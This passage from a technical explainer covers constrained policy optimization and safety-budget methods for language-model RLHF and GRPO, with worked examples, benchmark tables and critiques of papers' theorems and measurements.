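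Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit, provided the first policy is safe and the expectations are exact. This update penalizes moving away from the old policy. They chose not to use it because, with γ close to 1, the penalty is so large that the steps would be too small to be practical.

### What happened in the experiments

The 2017 experiments tested simulated robots on two kinds of task. In Circle, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe strip. In Gather, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, which did only the Circle task. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather (about one bomb every ten episodes) to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. Achiam and colleagues ran each setting with 5 or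 10 random seeds.

CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at it in both point-mass tasks. An unconstrained method exceeded the limit, which confirmed that the constraint was needed. The main competing method carried a Lagrange multiplier over from one update to the next. It usually ended within the limit, but its cost spiked in Ant-Circle around the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier rose too slowly. CPO avoids this delay by computing its multiplier from scratch at every update.

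A fixed penalty did worse. In Ant-Circle, an ant trained with a penalty weight of 1 accumulated enormous constraint costs, and one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

The evidence on violations during training is weaker than it sounds. Achiam and colleagues plotted average costs but didn't count violations, and an average can stay within the limit even when some runs exceed it. Most of the main plots also show the pessimistic cost, which adds the predicted probability of entering a dangerous area soon. When they limited the plain cost instead, CPO slightly exceeded the limit. For the ant and the humanoid, one setting for estimating cost advantages greatly overstated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps until they changed it.

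Two years later, CPO did much worse on a harder test, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated robot tasks whose layout changes in every episode. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly compared with methods that use an adjustable multiplier. This is fairly strong evidence, since Achiam had led the work on CPO. They also recommended measuring safety by the average cost over the whole of training, which would count violations that may not show up in learning curves.

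More recent tests gave similar results. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran CPO on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. CPO finished over the limit on at least four of them, with a highest cost of 33.3. The tests used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, as in the calculation above, so the real error was far smaller than 1,400 but large enough to break the limit.

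### Limiting the chance of a very high cost

CPO limits the average cost per episode, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still produce some episodes with very high costs. If 95 episodes out of 100 have a cost of 0 and five have a cost of 200, the average is 10, which satisfies a limit of 10. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by limiting the highest cost at any single step of an episode. It keeps the mean of this highest cost, plus a multiple of its variance, below the limit so that most episodes also stay below it.

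Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ. The obvious way is to count the episodes that go over. But if only 2% do, 1,000 episodes contain about 20 useful examples, and the gradient is very noisy. Their method, which they call Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with μ below ℓ,

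P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

For the right-hand side to be at most 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The inequality requires a larger margin because it has to hold for every distribution.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that must avoid hazards (PointGoal) and a small frozen lake with dangerous tiles (IcyLake). They allowed a 2% chance of going over the threshold and ran each method 30 times. For the second half of training, the table shows the share of episodes over the threshold, followed by the average reward. Here, CPO limits the number of bad episodes, and CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes.

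| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. On PointGoal, it earned a third as much as CPO. Canary and CVaR-CPO both stayed within 2% in 87% of PointGoal runs, but CVaR-CPO earned more reward.

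Canary's guarantee also doesn't fully explain its success. Every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended up violating the method's Cantelli constraint. The constraint required the mean to be seven standard deviations below the threshold, but it was typically about six below on EcoAnt and five on PointGoal. The real violation rate was still below 2% in most runs because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to their method, but they state that the bound leaves out errors in estimating advantages and costs from samples. In practice, the inequality's extra margin seems to have covered those errors.

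This approach also needs nonzero costs to be common. If almost every episode has zero cost, the mean and variance also depend on a few examples, and the advantage over counting disappears. That could be a problem for a chat model that rarely gives harmful answers, unless the harm score also gives small values to slightly bad answers.

### Returning to the limit faster

Belouadah and colleagues' own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), accepts that training will sometimes go over the limit and tries to bring the policy back quickly. It keeps an ordinary multiplier λ, but while the cost is too high it uses

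λ + α(J_C − b)/‖g_c‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The extra term comes from the distance to the safety boundary. If the cost were linear, the shortest way back would have length (J_C − b)/‖g_c‖. In the two-weight example, after CPO's first update, this gives 0.0192, and the true distance is 0.0196.

The correction needed for a given excess depends on the gradient's length. If the cost is 2 over the limit and the gradient has length 1, the boundary is about 2 units away. If the gradient has length 4, the boundary is about half a unit away, and a correction designed for the first case would overshoot. The extra term is zero once the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

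Belouadah and colleagues found that CSPO finished within the limit of 25 on all nine tasks. On all four navigation tasks, it also earned the highest reward of any method that finished within the limit. After going over the limit on PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds of training to get back within it, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag, a standard multiplier method.

CSPO still had about 66 violations in a PointGoal run of 500 rounds, compared with 112 for PPO-Lag. On PointButton it had more than PPO-Lag, 104 compared with 83. A small enough step is guaranteed to reduce the excess only when the excess is above a certain size, so small violations can persist. CSPO therefore does not keep every update safe, as Achiam and colleagues set out to do.

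## Safe RLHF: an adjustable penalty on harm

The simpler alternative to CPO, a multiplier that carries over from one update to the next, became popular for language models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used it to make a chat model more helpful while limiting its average harm score. The paper's objective is still the standard one in constrained RLHF, according to *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

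### Separate labels for help and harm

In RLHF, annotators usually choose the better of two answers. This is awkward when the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, because a detailed answer does more of what the user wanted but a refusal is safer, and the annotator has to weigh both in a single choice.

Dai and colleagues had annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. The annotators then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The improvement is modest, and both models described below learn from labels on which annotators still disagreed about a third of the time.

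The reward model R(x,y) learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model C(x,y) learns from the harm rankings and the safety marks together. If y₁ is the more harmful answer of a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term falls as the more harmful answer gets a higher cost than the other. The last two fall as unsafe answers move above zero and safe ones below it. So the sign of the cost marks an answer as safe or unsafe, and its size measures by how much. Rankings alone couldn't do this, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the rankings unchanged.

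### The objective and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues would have liked to require C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. They judged this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximize E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ b

The budget b was 0 in their first round of training and −3 afterwards. The Lagrangian turns this into a problem without a constraint:

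min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −E[R(x,y)] + λ(E[C(x,y)] − b)

If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner maximum is infinite because λ can grow without bound. The maximizing λ makes the penalty zero for any policy within the budget, so an exact solution would always stay within it.

Training only approximates this, by taking turns. PPO first improves the policy on R − λC with the current λ, along with the usual KL penalty. It divides the result by 1 + λ, so that a heavier penalty doesn't also make the step longer. The multiplier then moves:

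ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + αλₖ(E[C(x,y)] − b)

Here α is a learning rate, and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for the expected cost.

The table shows three updates. The average costs are invented, but α = 0.04, b = −3 and the starting λ of 1 come from the third round. The last column is λ/(1 + λ), the weight on harm in the next policy update.

| Update | Average cost | Distance above the budget | New λ | Weight on harm |
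|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 1.38 | 58% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 3 | −7 | −4 | 1.25 | 56% |

In the first update, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 8 = 0.32, which makes λ about 1.38. By the second update, the cost has fallen a lot but is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising. By the third, the cost is well below the limit and λ falls, though harm still has more weight than its initial 50%.

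Because the rule changes the logarithm of λ, the penalty never reaches zero. It also reacts slowly when λ is small. The first update raises λ by 38% if λ starts at 1, but by only 3% if it starts at 0.1. If a model had been safe for so long that λ had shrunk, and it then suddenly became harmful, the penalty would respond weakly.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. In each round, they sampled three to six answers per prompt, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the chat model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The three resulting models are Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

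On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In head-to-head comparisons by people, Beaver-v3's Elo score was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Beaver-v3's answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

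This was an impressive result in 2023, but it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed, because the experiment also added new attack prompts, fresh labels and repeated training. Alpaca-7B was also harmful about half the time to begin with, so the experiment shows a model learning to be safe, which is a different problem from keeping a chat model's existing refusals intact while it learns something else.

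Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier against fixed weights by training on R − νC with seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, produced worse results than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match it. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show that for any given λ the ideal policy is

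π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp((R(x,y) − λC(x,y))/β)

where π₀ is the reference model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. They also show that the best policy under the constraint has this form for some particular λ. If both methods trained to the end, the right fixed weight would give the same model. Safe RLHF's advantage must then come from how training gets there, or from the gaps between the seven weights.

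Liu and colleagues used this formula to avoid reinforcement learning. For a given λ, they relabelled pairs of answers according to R − λC and trained directly on the new preferences. With a budget of 0 and λ = 0.4, their model had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58. On the same 2,000 prompts, Beaver-v1 had a reward of 0.39 and a cost of −11.64, so it was far safer than the budget required but much less helpful than their model. Liu and colleagues started from a newer base model, Llama 2, which may explain part of the gap.

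Later tests of Safe RLHF models also gave worse safety results. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge Beaver-v1's answers to several sets of mostly harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated only 51% of the answers safe. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that a Safe RLHF model gave unsafe answers to 43% of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test. The 2.45% figure comes from testing the third model on Dai and colleagues' own prompts, some of which came from the same attacks that supplied training data.

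### A multiplier that reacts late and may circle

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the model stays within the budget during training. The multiplier adjusts only after the model has produced harmful answers, and the same kind of delay let costs spike when the simulated ant learned to run. For a chat model, this matters mainly if the developer stops training early, because harmful answers during training go to the cost model and not to users.

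The multiplier can also overshoot in both directions. A high λ makes the model very cautious, λ then falls, the model becomes more harmful, and λ rises again. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple problem in which one player raises a product and the other lowers it. With one number per player, the updates are

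xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + αyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − αxₜ

The solution is (0,0), but each step multiplies the pair's distance from it by √(1 + α²), which is always more than 1. With α = 0.1, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps and is about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps as it was at the start.

The circling in this example is worse than in real training, where the KL penalty damps it. The example still shows why the usual guarantees cover only an average over all the versions produced during training, whereas developers normally release the last one. Li, Ju and Shroff address this by predicting the next gradient for both the policy and the multiplier, then using the prediction to correct the real update. They prove that the last version converges to the best policy if training can set the policy's probabilities freely. For a real neural network, they prove only that the last version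 ends up near the best policy, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof also requires that at least one policy be strictly within the limit.

### A low average can hide harmful answers

Suppose a model answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of 0 even though one answer is harmful. The extremely cautious answer offsets the harmful one, an effect Peng, Guo and colleagues call safety compensation.

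Liu and colleagues' model with an average cost of −0.58 met the limit on average cost, but the costs of individual answers varied by about 17 around that average. If the costs were spread evenly on both sides of the average, nearly half of the answers had costs above zero, which counts as harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which counts only costs above zero:

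maximize E[R(x,y)] − λE[max(C(x,y), 0)]

again with a KL penalty. In the two-prompt example, the rectified costs are 0 and 5, so the penalty is 2.5λ and making the first answer still more cautious does nothing to reduce it. In each batch, RePO trains on reward alone for safe answers, and on reward and cost together for unsafe ones. The penalty weight rises with every harmful answer and never falls:

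λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + αE[max(C(x,y), 0)]

Peng, Guo and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and on Llama-3.2-3B, which they first trained to follow instructions. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The cost model and GPT-4 scored answers to largely different prompts, so results are comparable only within a column.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in reward |
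|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Both Safe RLHF models kept their average cost well below the limit of 0, but the cost model used to measure those averages also classified 9% of one model's answers and 23% of the other's as unsafe. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on prompts for which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already acceptable. Safe RLHF therefore put little pressure on the model to become safer, and about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training, compared with only a few under RePO.

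Some of RePO's gain over Safe RLHF may come from training differences other than the rectified penalty, although Peng, Guo and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the penalty alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, they used a learning rate for RePO that was 2.5 times the one for Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B, they compared their own training run with the published Beaver-v1.

RePO's theorem also guarantees more than the method can achieve in practice. Under the theorem, the rectified problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, provided λ can grow without limit. But a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, unless the developer cuts off unlikely words. So if any harmful answer exists, the strict requirement can't hold exactly, and λ would rise forever. Peng, Guo and colleagues capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. With a cap, RePO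 penalizes harmful answers strongly, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address the same weakness by comparing the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and measure the gap at each rank. Ideally, the new model would have a lower cost at every rank, including among the worst answers. They report that their method's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on prompts unlike the training data, and similarly helpful.

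But their constraint is weaker than this ideal. It only requires the total improvement, summed over the ranks that improved, to reach a set amount. If two equally likely costs change from −10 and 5 to −30 and 10, the measured improvement is 10, and the harmful answer's increase from 5 to 10 isn't counted. Giving more weight to the highest costs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A later section covers methods that limit the share of prompts that get worse.

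### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues drop the moving multiplier altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps the limit on the average but maximizes

E[R(x,y)] − λ max(E[C(x,y)] − b, 0)

with a constant λ. The penalty applies in full when a batch is over the budget and disappears when it is not.

The earlier two-weight example shows why this is attractive. Its best safe point has a cost of 0 and a multiplier of about 1.41. The table compares the best points under an ordinary fixed weight, which rewards extra safety even below the limit, with those under a penalty that stops at the limit.

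| Weight | Ordinary penalty | Penalty that stops at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost 0.25, utility loss −0.5 | cost 0.25, utility loss −0.5 |
| 2 | cost −0.125, utility loss 0 | cost 0, utility loss −0.207 |

A weight of 1 is too small for either penalty. With a weight of 2, the ordinary penalty makes the model safer than necessary and eliminates the entire gain in utility. With the other penalty, any weight of 2 or more leads exactly to the best safe point, so the developer only has to choose a weight that is large enough. This works because the example is convex, unlike the training of a language model.

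Pandit and colleagues claim that if every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, and λ ≥ R_max/ε, then the policy that maximizes their objective exceeds the budget by at most ε on average and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget. The claim about reward is correct, but the claim about safety doesn't follow from the stated assumptions, because the proof also assumes that the best policy within the budget has an average reward of at least zero.

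A small counterexample shows the problem. Let R_max be 1 and ε be 0.1, so the theorem requires λ = 10. Suppose only two answers are possible. The first has a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the budget, so its total score is −1. The second has a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 above the budget, so its total score is 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5. The best policy therefore always gives the second answer and exceeds the budget by 0.15, more than the 0.1 the theorem allows.

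Setting λ ≥ 2R_max/ε repairs the guarantee. The policy that maximizes the objective must score at least as well as the best safe policy, so its penalty can't exceed its advantage in reward, which is at most 2R_max.

Even the corrected theorem guarantees nothing about the models that Pandit and colleagues trained. They used λ = 20 and clipped rewards at 50, which gives a bound of ε = 5, but their costs run only from 0 to 1. A useful bound of 0.05 would need λ = 2,000. At λ = 30, all the answers were safe according to their cost model, but many became much less helpful. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which nobody can check for a neural network.

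The budget was also loose. The listed thresholds, −0.4 and −0.5, make sense only with Safe RLHF's reversed sign, where they mean average harm scores of 0.4 and 0.5. A model would meet either limit if 40% of its answers were plainly harmful, each scored 1, and the other 60% were harmless and scored 0. Because scores can't go below zero, very cautious answers earn no extra credit, but this helps only if the budget is small.

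The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and Pandit and colleagues tested the two changes separately. People judged one answer to each of the 200 JailbreakBench prompts.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adjustable | 57.0% | 47.0% |
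| Safe RLHF | fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | adjustable | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty alone raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points, a little over two standard errors with this many prompts. The new cost model alone raised it by 14 points, and the two together raised it by 34.5. The new cost model had some advantage on this test because Pandit and colleagues built its dataset partly from 200 attack prompts in the style of JailbreakBench.

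The CS-RLHF researchers criticize Safe RLHF's cost model for treating harmless answers as harmful, a bias that matters for any safety budget. In their test, it marked 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and its overall accuracy was 58%. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% for their model. The gap is so large that the two groups probably didn't apply the model in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of CS-RLHF's advantage comes from a better cost model and how much from a badly calibrated baseline.

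## When the harm score is biased: a safety budget in GRPO

If a scorer rates every answer 0.16 too high, a fixed penalty still works, because the error doesn't change how answers compare with each other. Under a safety budget, the same error can push the multiplier up throughout training. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) studied this with GRPO and Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a model with about 2 billion weights that reads images and text. The goal was to make the model as helpful as possible within two budgets: it could help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones.

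### The scorer's two jobs

The scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that Han used without further training. It answers yes-or-no questions about each response, and its probability of "yes" is the score. For a harmful request, p_h is the probability that the response gives practical help. For a harmless one, p_r is the probability that it refuses and p_f the probability that it is useful. Before any penalty, the rewards are

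harmful request: 1 − p_h

harmless request: 0.65p_f + 0.35(1 − p_r)

Training subtracts λ_h p_h from the first and λ_r p_r from the second. After every step, each multiplier changes by

λ ← λ + 0.5(average score − 0.10)

and stays between 0 and 10. The average is a moving average over recent batches. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this one can fall to zero.

GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, so the scores must rank those responses correctly. The average score must also equal the real rate of harm or refusal, because the multiplier depends on how that average compares with the budget.

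The scorer ranked responses fairly well, giving a harmful response a higher score than a safe one 84% to 90% of the time. But it overestimated how often the model refused harmless training prompts. Its average refusal score on them was 0.18, while the model refused only 2%.

### Why the bias changes the budget

Let ε now stand for the budget, h for the true rate and b for the scorer's bias, so that the average score is h + b. Han proves that the multiplier can come to rest in only three ways:

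- between 0 and the cap, with h = ε − b
- at 0, with h ≤ ε − b
- at the cap, with h ≥ ε − b

The proof follows from the update rule, which adds a multiple of h + b − ε to the multiplier. Between its two limits, the multiplier stays constant only if h + b − ε is zero. At 0, it stays constant if the update is zero or negative, because it can't go lower, and at the cap, it stays constant if the update is zero or positive. Rearranging gives the three conditions.

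To meet the refusal budget, the true refusal rate would have to be at most ε − b = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. This is impossible, so the multiplier would rise to its cap of 10 if training ran long enough. At a true refusal rate of 2%, each step adds 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04, so reaching the cap would take about 250 steps. Training lasted only 80 steps, enough to add 3.2 at that rate, and in one of Han's runs the multiplier ended at 2.8.

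With λ_r at 2.8, the weight against refusing harmless requests rises from 0.35 to 3.15, nine times its original value. The model learns to refuse less in general, including when requests are harmful, which makes the harm budget harder to meet.

A negative bias in the harm score is more dangerous than a positive one, because the constraint looks satisfied when it isn't. If the score is 0.05 too low on average, a budget of 10% allows an actual harm rate of 15%.

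Han tested these predictions with a commercial scorer called Jev, whose scores were closer to the real rates. Raising every score to the same power changes the average but not the ranking. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.81 with a power of 0.3, and 0.125 with a power of 3. The reward still used the original scores, so only the penalty and the multiplier changed. The table shows averages over three runs on held-out prompts.

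| Score used for the budget | Harm multiplier | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Too high (power of 0.3) | rose to the cap | 7.1% |
| Original | settled between 0 and the cap | 7.5% |
| Calibrated to labelled responses | settled between 0 and the cap | 5.8% |
| Too low (power of 3) | fell to 0 | 12.2% |

Without a budget, the rate was 11.0%, so the budget gave no benefit when the score was too low. When the score was too high, harm stayed fairly low, but the outcome depended on the cap, which the developer had chosen for other reasons. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI agents on clinical tasks, capped its safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and warns that this doesn't guarantee the constraint holds.

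### How group standardization cancels the multiplier

Even a perfectly calibrated score wouldn't have been enough with standard GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

On a harmful request, the reward for response i is

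rᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − λpᵢ = 1 − (1 + λ)pᵢ

If the harm scores have mean p̄ and standard deviation σ, the rewards have mean 1 − (1 + λ)p̄ and standard deviation (1 + λ)σ. The advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − p̄)/((1 + λ)σ) = −(pᵢ − p̄)/σ

and λ has disappeared. However high the multiplier goes, harmful requests have the same influence on training as before.

Here are four invented responses to one harmful request:

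| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reward, λ = 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reward, λ = 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Standard GRPO advantage, λ = 0 or 4 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| Advantage without the division, λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Advantage without the division, λ = 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The cancellation is exact only if the reward and the penalty use the same score. If the penalty uses a calibrated version, the harm multiplier λ can slightly change the advantages within a group. But their standard deviation is still 1, so λ can't make harmful requests count for more overall. In Han's three runs with standard GRPO and a calibrated score, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. Harm on held-out prompts averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a budget.

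Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, had already analysed the more general case, in which the reward R and the cost C are different quantities. Let Z_R and Z_C be their standardized versions. Standardizing the combined reward R − λC then gives

A = (σ_R/σ_S)Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S)Z_C

where σ_R, σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations within the group of R, C and R − λC. The multiplier doesn't cancel here, but its real strength is λσ_C/σ_S, which changes from group to group. Suppose σ_R is 0.5, σ_C is 0.1 and the two are uncorrelated. Raising λ from 1 to 10 then raises the real weight on the cost from 0.20 to 0.89, less than five times, and cuts the weight on the reward from 0.98 to 0.45.

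Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardizes the reward and the cost separately before combining them:

A = Z_R − λZ_C

For Han's harmful requests, this gives −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − p̄)/σ, so the multiplier remains in the expression. Unlike Han, Girgis and colleagues also rescale their weights to add up to 1.

The other remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as in the last two rows of the table. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this because the division changes the gradient of the Lagrangian. Subtracting the group average only shrinks that gradient by a constant factor (3/4 for groups of four).

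Constrained GRPO changes the gradient. It gives more weight to a cost that varies little within a group, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. If the multiplier settles between its limits, the average cost still equals the budget, because that equality depends only on the multiplier's update. But the model may not be the most useful one the budget allows.

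In practice the method worked better than standardizing the combined reward. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on simulated driving and aimed for 99% compliance with several rules. In real scenes it stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time, which missed the target but beat the 88.7% they got when they combined the rewards first. On GSM8K they rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint, and a 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right instead of 73.1%. PPO with a multiplier did about as well, at 89.1%. None of these experiments measured harmful answers.

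### What calibration changed

Han's main experiment used Constrained GRPO's separate standardization. The harmful training set had 120 requests, and the original model had given both harmful and safe responses to each one in four attempts. GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, so the harm score provides no training signal when every response is equally harmful. The 200 harmless training requests came from MOSSBench, a collection of image questions that look risky but aren't.

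The main test used 1,037 adversarial prompts from four collections, and Qwen3.8-Max, a larger language model, judged the responses. HADES, a separate test that hides harmful intent in specially made images, was not used in training or calibration. Results for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Model | Harm, main test | Harm, HADES | Refusals, 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
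| Before training | 17.1% | 48.4% | 3.0% |
| No budget | 8.9% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Budget, raw score | 7.6% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Budget, calibrated score | 4.8% | 12.8% | 4.0% |

The calibrated version was safer than the version without a budget in every run on both tests. The gain was largest for attacks in the main test that put the request in the image, where harm fell from 10.1% to 5.1%.

This is good evidence that calibration helps, but weaker evidence that the budget works as a limit. The model without a budget was already below 10% on the main test. The budget applies only to the training prompts, and even the calibrated model exceeded the budget on HADES.

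In one calibrated run, the judge found harm in only 3.2% of training responses over the last 20 steps. If the multiplier had settled between its limits, the rate should have been about 10%. The multiplier must still have been falling, so a longer run might have allowed more harm.

Comparing budgets tests the limit more directly. With Jev's scores, budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% gave held-out harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% in one run each, compared with 12.2% without a budget. The budget controls the harm rate, but only loosely after 80 steps. Under the 5% budget, the measured rate on training prompts was still about 9% at the end, and the multiplier was still rising.

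Han also trained an 8-billion-parameter model that met the harm budget from the start. With calibrated scores, the multiplier stayed inactive. With raw scores, adding the safety constraint raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

A developer could also instruct the original model to decline harmful requests. This cut harm to 5.0% on the main test and 12.4% on HADES, about the same as calibrated training, but the model also refused 25 of the 100 harmless requests.

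### Two figures for over-refusal

Han's abstract reports an over-refusal rate of at most 2%, while the detailed results report 4% for the same method, because the two figures cover different prompts. The 4% covers 100 held-out MOSSBench requests, and the 2% covers 400 requests, apparently the same 100 plus 300 safe situations from another test, MSSBench, where the model refused fewer than 1%. Four refusals among the 100 and two among the 300 would be 1.5% of the 400, which is consistent with the abstract.

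The 4% figure is more useful to a developer worried about harmless requests that look dangerous, because the larger set is mostly easier cases. It is higher than the 1.3% without a budget, so calibrated training may have made the model more cautious. But the difference is about three requests in 100, too few to be sure.

### What calibration needs

Han calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. This function replaces each score with roughly the average label of responses that had similar scores. If only 2% of responses with refusal scores around 0.2 were actually refusals, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.02. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to about 0.01.

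The labelled responses should come from the whole course of training. Han first trained a model without a budget and sampled its responses along the way. The refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, but the harm bias changed a lot. The scorer underestimated harm by 0.24 early on, but the average bias over the whole run was only −0.02. Labels from the starting model alone would have given the wrong correction for later responses.

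The penalty and the multiplier's update should use the calibrated score, while the basic reward should keep the raw score. Isotonic regression gives many different responses the same value, which removes differences that GRPO could learn from. In one run with Jev's scores, harm was 7.0% when the calibrated score was used everywhere and 5.7% when the basic reward kept the raw score.

Simpler repairs did worse than calibration. Raising the refusal budget to 26% cancels the bias of 0.16 in theory, but it gave 9.5% harm, compared with 7.1% for calibration, partly because it leaves the harm score uncorrected. These runs did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, which is why the calibrated figure is higher than in the main results.

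### When the judge is wrong

Calibration makes the scorer match the labels it is given. Han's labels came from Qwen3.8-Max, the same model that judged the final results, so any systematic error in that judge affects both training and testing.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for such errors. If the true rate is h, the judge catches a fraction q₁ of the harmful responses and correctly clears a fraction q₀ of the safe ones, the judged rate is

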